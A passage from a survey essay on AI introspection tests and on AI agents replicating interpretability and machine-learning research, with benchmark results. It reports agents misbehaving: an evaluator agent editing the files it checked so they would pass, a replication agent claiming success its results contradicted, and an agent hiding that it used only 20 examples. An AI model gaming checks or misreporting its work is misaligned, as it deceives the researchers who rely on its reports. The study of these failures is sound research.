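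With the original two options, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B behaved like Claude, with few false alarms and a fair rate of detection. Gemma-3-27B largely did too, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. But the two models most like Claude also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, none of those that had passed the simpler test could reliably tell the difference.

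Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel conclude only that the original test cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They and Lindsey disagree partly about what "introspection" means. Lindsey requires a model to register something about its own state before it speaks, but he allows that it may register only that a thought was unusual in its context. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel apply a stricter standard, under which the model must represent its own state as such, and they think that settling whether it does will ultimately take evidence from inside the network.

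The objection remains open for Claude. The obsessive prompt is only text, so an outsider with access to Opus 4.1 could send it and count how often the model reports an injected thought. Frequent reports would make Lindsey's result look much more like a general sense that something is odd. If there were no reports, researchers would still need to compare them with trials that use real injections under the same instructions, which only Anthropic can run.

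## 2026: AI agents as replicators

AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code over many steps, give researchers a new way to test whether a paper contains enough detail to replicate its results. Most people who replicated the results described so far could consult released code or someone who had worked on the original, so it is hard to know how they would have done with the paper alone. An experimenter can give an agent only the paper and check the log to see what the agent used. The experimenter can also repeat the trial from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

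Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set out this sort of test for the social sciences. Researchers communicate through publications rather than code, so a paper's description of its methods ought to be enough to rewrite the analysis from scratch. Interpretability looks even better suited to agents. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and interventions can test the findings. He adds that by 2025 the difficulty had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

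However, the test has a serious flaw. A model has probably read about the most famous circuits during training, so it may repeat the published answer instead of working it out from the paper or the experiments.

### Ten known circuits and a second agent to check them

In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Tan and four colleagues had agents replicate ten known results, including induction heads, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, and modular addition. Each agent received a goal, a hypothesis to test, an experimental set-up and some suggested methods, so their success or failure is weak evidence of whether the original papers alone would have been enough to replicate the results.

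The team was mainly interested in evaluation. It built another agent, MechEvalAgent, on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and used it to check the ten replications, ten studies of open questions by agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers. As *The Story is Not the Science* describes, the evaluator checks three things:

1. **Coherence.** It compares the plan, the code, the recorded results and the conclusions. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter and whether the report states their uncertainty.
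2. **Reproducibility.** It runs the code, then tries to obtain the results again in a fresh session from the plan and code. It cannot see the original report during this step, which stops it from copying the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results.
3. **Generalizability.** It gets up to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding also holds.

Every item on the checklist is pass or fail, and an item passes only if it does so in three separate runs.

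Three of the researchers assessed the same 30 outputs with the same checklists, one person per output. They agreed with the evaluator more than 80 percent of the time on each of the three dimensions. When the team stopped the evaluator from running code, or let it read only the final report, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average, slightly worse than a coin toss.

The human reviewers found 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed, across all three kinds of output. Some of the 51 are disagreements over how to read the checklist, such as whether copying a block of code to run it on new inputs counts as redundant, rather than clear errors. The people who rated the evaluator's work above 4.7 out of 5 had also helped build it. In one of the 20 problems that only the humans caught, an agent reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron as though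 it covered a whole multilingual task, when the figure came from the translation part alone.

The agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit drew a conclusion that its test results did not support. It carried out all five steps of its plan and wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But in its verification test, the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87 percent for the published circuit. If the full model's logit difference was 3.56, as in the original study, the agent's circuit would have scored about −0.15, a slight preference for the wrong name.

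This is weak evidence against the original circuit, which many people have rebuilt. The agent more likely made a programming error or chose the wrong heads, and it should have reported a failed replication and looked for the cause. The team suspects that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. If so, memory both made the test too easy and led the agent to report a false success.

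Agents also omit details from their own write-ups. In a replication of a circuit that completes three-letter acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. The evaluator used the whole dataset, as the instructions said, and got 0.72. The human repositories had gaps too. One lacked the code for probes and adversarial tests reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. More than 90 percent of the 30 outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, although the standard is strict because a single failure in three runs counts as failing.

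The evaluator needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so it could justify a pass, even though it had been told not to.

### When the agent already knows the circuit

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) examines the memory problem. The team gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each part does. Two of the circuits identify indirect objects, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects and track which object is in which box.

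For each part, the agent looked at 20 prompts, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its explanation. It used its tools about 14 times per part on average. Claude then grouped parts with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the descriptions human researchers had published.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that the agent scored relatively high but usually fell short of a perfect match and did not consistently reach the human level. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in one go, did about as well. The agent had also designed new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held more widely, but this did not count toward its score because the evaluation compared final answers.

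The scores also need a chance baseline, because GPT-5 had to pick one of the published descriptions. An explanation matched at random would be right half the time for the greater-than circuit, which has only two descriptions, and one time in seven for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia, which has seven.

The team then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the main classes of heads and named individual heads by layer and number, including three name movers and four S-inhibition heads. During the analysis, however, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. It had also made mistakes, even though it apparently knew the answer. New wording and mistakes are therefore not evidence that an agent worked out a result itself. Claude did not directly recall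 the published result for the task with boxes, but it could still guess a similar algorithm.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the team corrupted their results:

result shown = (1 − α) · true result + α · shuffled result

If Claude were only reciting from memory, the corruption should make little difference. Its accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence. At lower levels, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have recovered the pattern by comparing many prompts, since shuffling is random and the true signal is not. The test also can't rule out a mixture, in which Claude recalls the hypothesis and the experiments fail to contradict it.

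The published answers are not always reliable either. Tigges and colleagues had called head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases, so an agent that described it accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

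The team's alternative needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers measured the effect of swapping each pair of heads, then scored how well a proposed grouping keeps similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, the human groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. On the colour task, the human groups scored only 0.02, about the same as the agent's. The method doesn't test whether a group's description is correct, but an agent can't improve its score just by repeating a paper's terminology.

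### Circuits that the models had not read about

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by using less familiar circuits. They left out the indirect-object task because models might remember it. Their June 2026 benchmark contains 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as ones that sort a list or calculate the proportion of x's so far. The program determines what each part of the transformer should do, so no human has to interpret the parts.

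The agents received the location of each circuit and had to assign every part one of five roles, describe the part in words, and work out the overall task:

| Model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

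The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common role would be right 44 percent of the time. The agents' descriptions were much weaker. According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 percent for Claude.

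All these agents followed a fixed routine of observing, proposing a hypothesis and testing it. The team also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without imposing the routine. It identified the overall task as often as the structured version did, about 77 percent of the time. But it made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An agent can therefore still guess the task when a benchmark leaves out famous circuits to prevent recall.

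Khan and colleagues then tested the models on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The study that identified this circuit was published after the tested models' reported training cutoffs. Human raters judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the circuit's 10 parts correctly, GPT-5.4 described 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described only 1. Gemini had been the best at describing parts of the small networks, but here it often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, and the team wrote the reference answers itself, with one member who had also worked on the original study. The results suggest that scores on small, tidy circuits don't reliably predict performance on a real language model.

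Testing agents on unpublished work makes it harder for them to recall the results or find them online. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. They reported in August 2026 that the agents had done all the engineering without human help, but that the papers' original authors had firmly rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings. The trial tested original research, which is harder than replication, but the same design would work well for replication. An interpretability team could give an agent its methods section before publishing the results.

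### Finding one feature among 131,072

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the corresponding task is to find a feature that experts have already picked out. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) gave ten agents 20 such tasks. The tasks used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, and ready-made SAEs with 131,072 features each. An agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese text. It writes test passages, checks which features respond, narrows down the candidates and submits one.

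A good test passage rules out the obvious wrong answers. For example, a feature for Portuguese text should respond to a sentence in Portuguese but not to an English sentence about Portuguese. The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways:

- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is among all the active features with the experts' choice. A score of 100 means equally prominent. If the experts' feature ranks 10th on average and the agent's 30th, the score is 100 × 2 × 10 / (10 + 30) = 50.
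- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates passages that express the concept from similar and unrelated ones. A perfect score is 100, and chance scores zero.
- **Steering** measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's replies when researchers add the feature's direction to its activations. GPT-4o rates the replies, and only improvement over both the normal model and a random direction counts.

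These are the averages over three runs:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
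| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The first three agents' scores are too close to rank, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by about two points between runs. All ten agents were good at finding features that respond selectively to a concept, but their features steered the model at best little more than half as well as the experts' features did. Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own measurements.

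The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They could measure activations while they searched but could not try steering, so they had to submit a feature without testing it on the property where they lost the most points. At least one of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering examples, so people already knew that it steered well. Memorization is less of a worry here than with circuits. The agents had no internet access, and to recall an answer a model would have to remember one arbitrary number out of 131,072.

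### How much difference the code makes

None of these interpretability trials gave an agent a paper and withheld the code to see whether the text was enough. For that comparison one has to look at machine learning more broadly. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and fixed one numerical result to reproduce from each. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released and tried four agents once on every paper. The best results, from September 2026, were:

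| What the original authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data, but no code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

The drop from 41 to 15 percent is large, but missing code may not explain all of it. Each row covers different papers, and those without code may also be harder to implement or less clearly written. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same papers with and without the code. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that papers without code do have one advantage as a test, because a model is less likely to have seen unreleased code during training.

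Most attempts failed even when the agents had everything available, so the agents' shortcomings matter as much as the papers' gaps. On average, failed runs used only 29 percent of the computing time allowed. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Raff reproduced 63.5 percent of the papers he attempted without using the authors' code, but his criteria were different and he could return to a paper many times. The agent study did not test any agent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 15 percent is not necessarily the limit of what agents could do.

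In a much larger effort, people directed the agents. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide to the challenge, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML, another large conference, and noted that many papers come without code. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers over 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, but only 266 papers, or 12 percent, were fully reproduced. The judges also found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. At least one team must have made a mistake or tested something different each time, so a single failed run by an agent is weak evidence against a paper.

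### Supplying what the papers leave out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, attempted to measure the effect of missing knowledge by supplying it. Their system, which used Claude Opus 4.5 in March 2026, had to write code for 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. They borrowed three categories of tacit knowledge from a later book by Collins, the sociologist who had studied the laser builders, and built a way to recover each:

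- **Relational knowledge** is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know earlier work. The system compares the paper with those it cites and works out which pieces of their code to reuse or adapt.
- **Somatic knowledge** comes from practical experience. The system runs its code, reads the errors and training logs, and revises.
- **Collective knowledge** consists of a research community's habits, such as common training tricks. The system reproduces groups of similar papers and records what repeatedly helps.

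They measured the gap between the performance of the system's code and that of the official code. If the official program scores 0.80 and the new one 0.72, the gap is 10 percent. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100 percent. The full system averaged 10.04 percent across ten tasks, compared with about 34.7 percent for the best earlier system using the same model. Removing one source of knowledge at a time gave these gaps:

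| Version | Recommendation systems | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without relational knowledge | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without collective knowledge | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without somatic knowledge | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running and revising the code therefore made the greatest difference, about 40 percentage points. Much of this gain probably came from ordinary debugging, because the measure heavily penalises code that doesn't run. Some may also have come from tuning the code towards the published results, because the system could see how far its own results were from them while it revised. Matching numbers is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since experts who read the code rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for the best earlier system.

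The relational results are also limited, because more than 70 percent of the system's first draft for recommendation and time-series papers came from other papers' code, directly or after changes. They show how well an agent can do with a field's existing code, but not whether one paper is enough. The system also had to choose that code carefully. When Li and colleagues removed the step that selects relevant papers, the gap rose to 44 percent for recommendation systems and 48 percent for time series, although later stages also depended on that step.

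Interpretability was not among the three fields. Collective knowledge might be harder to recover there, because an agent that learned from SAE programs from early 2024 would have adopted ghost gradients just as Anthropic was abandoning them.

Some of the missing skill can come from training. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers and asked agents to reproduce it within an hour on part of one GPU. They trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, to direct a coding agent running on the much larger GPT-5.5. They rewarded it for experiments faithful to the paper's claim as well as for figures that looked right. In August 2026, Faraday scored on average 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5 on papers about AI for science that it had not trained on.

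GPT-5.5 and Faraday worked from the same papers, so the improvement must have come from better decisions about what the papers did not specify. An agent's failure is therefore a poor measure of how much a paper omits, because a better agent may fill the same gaps. However, the comparison does not show that either agent relied on the text alone, since the papers were famous and the agents had internet access.
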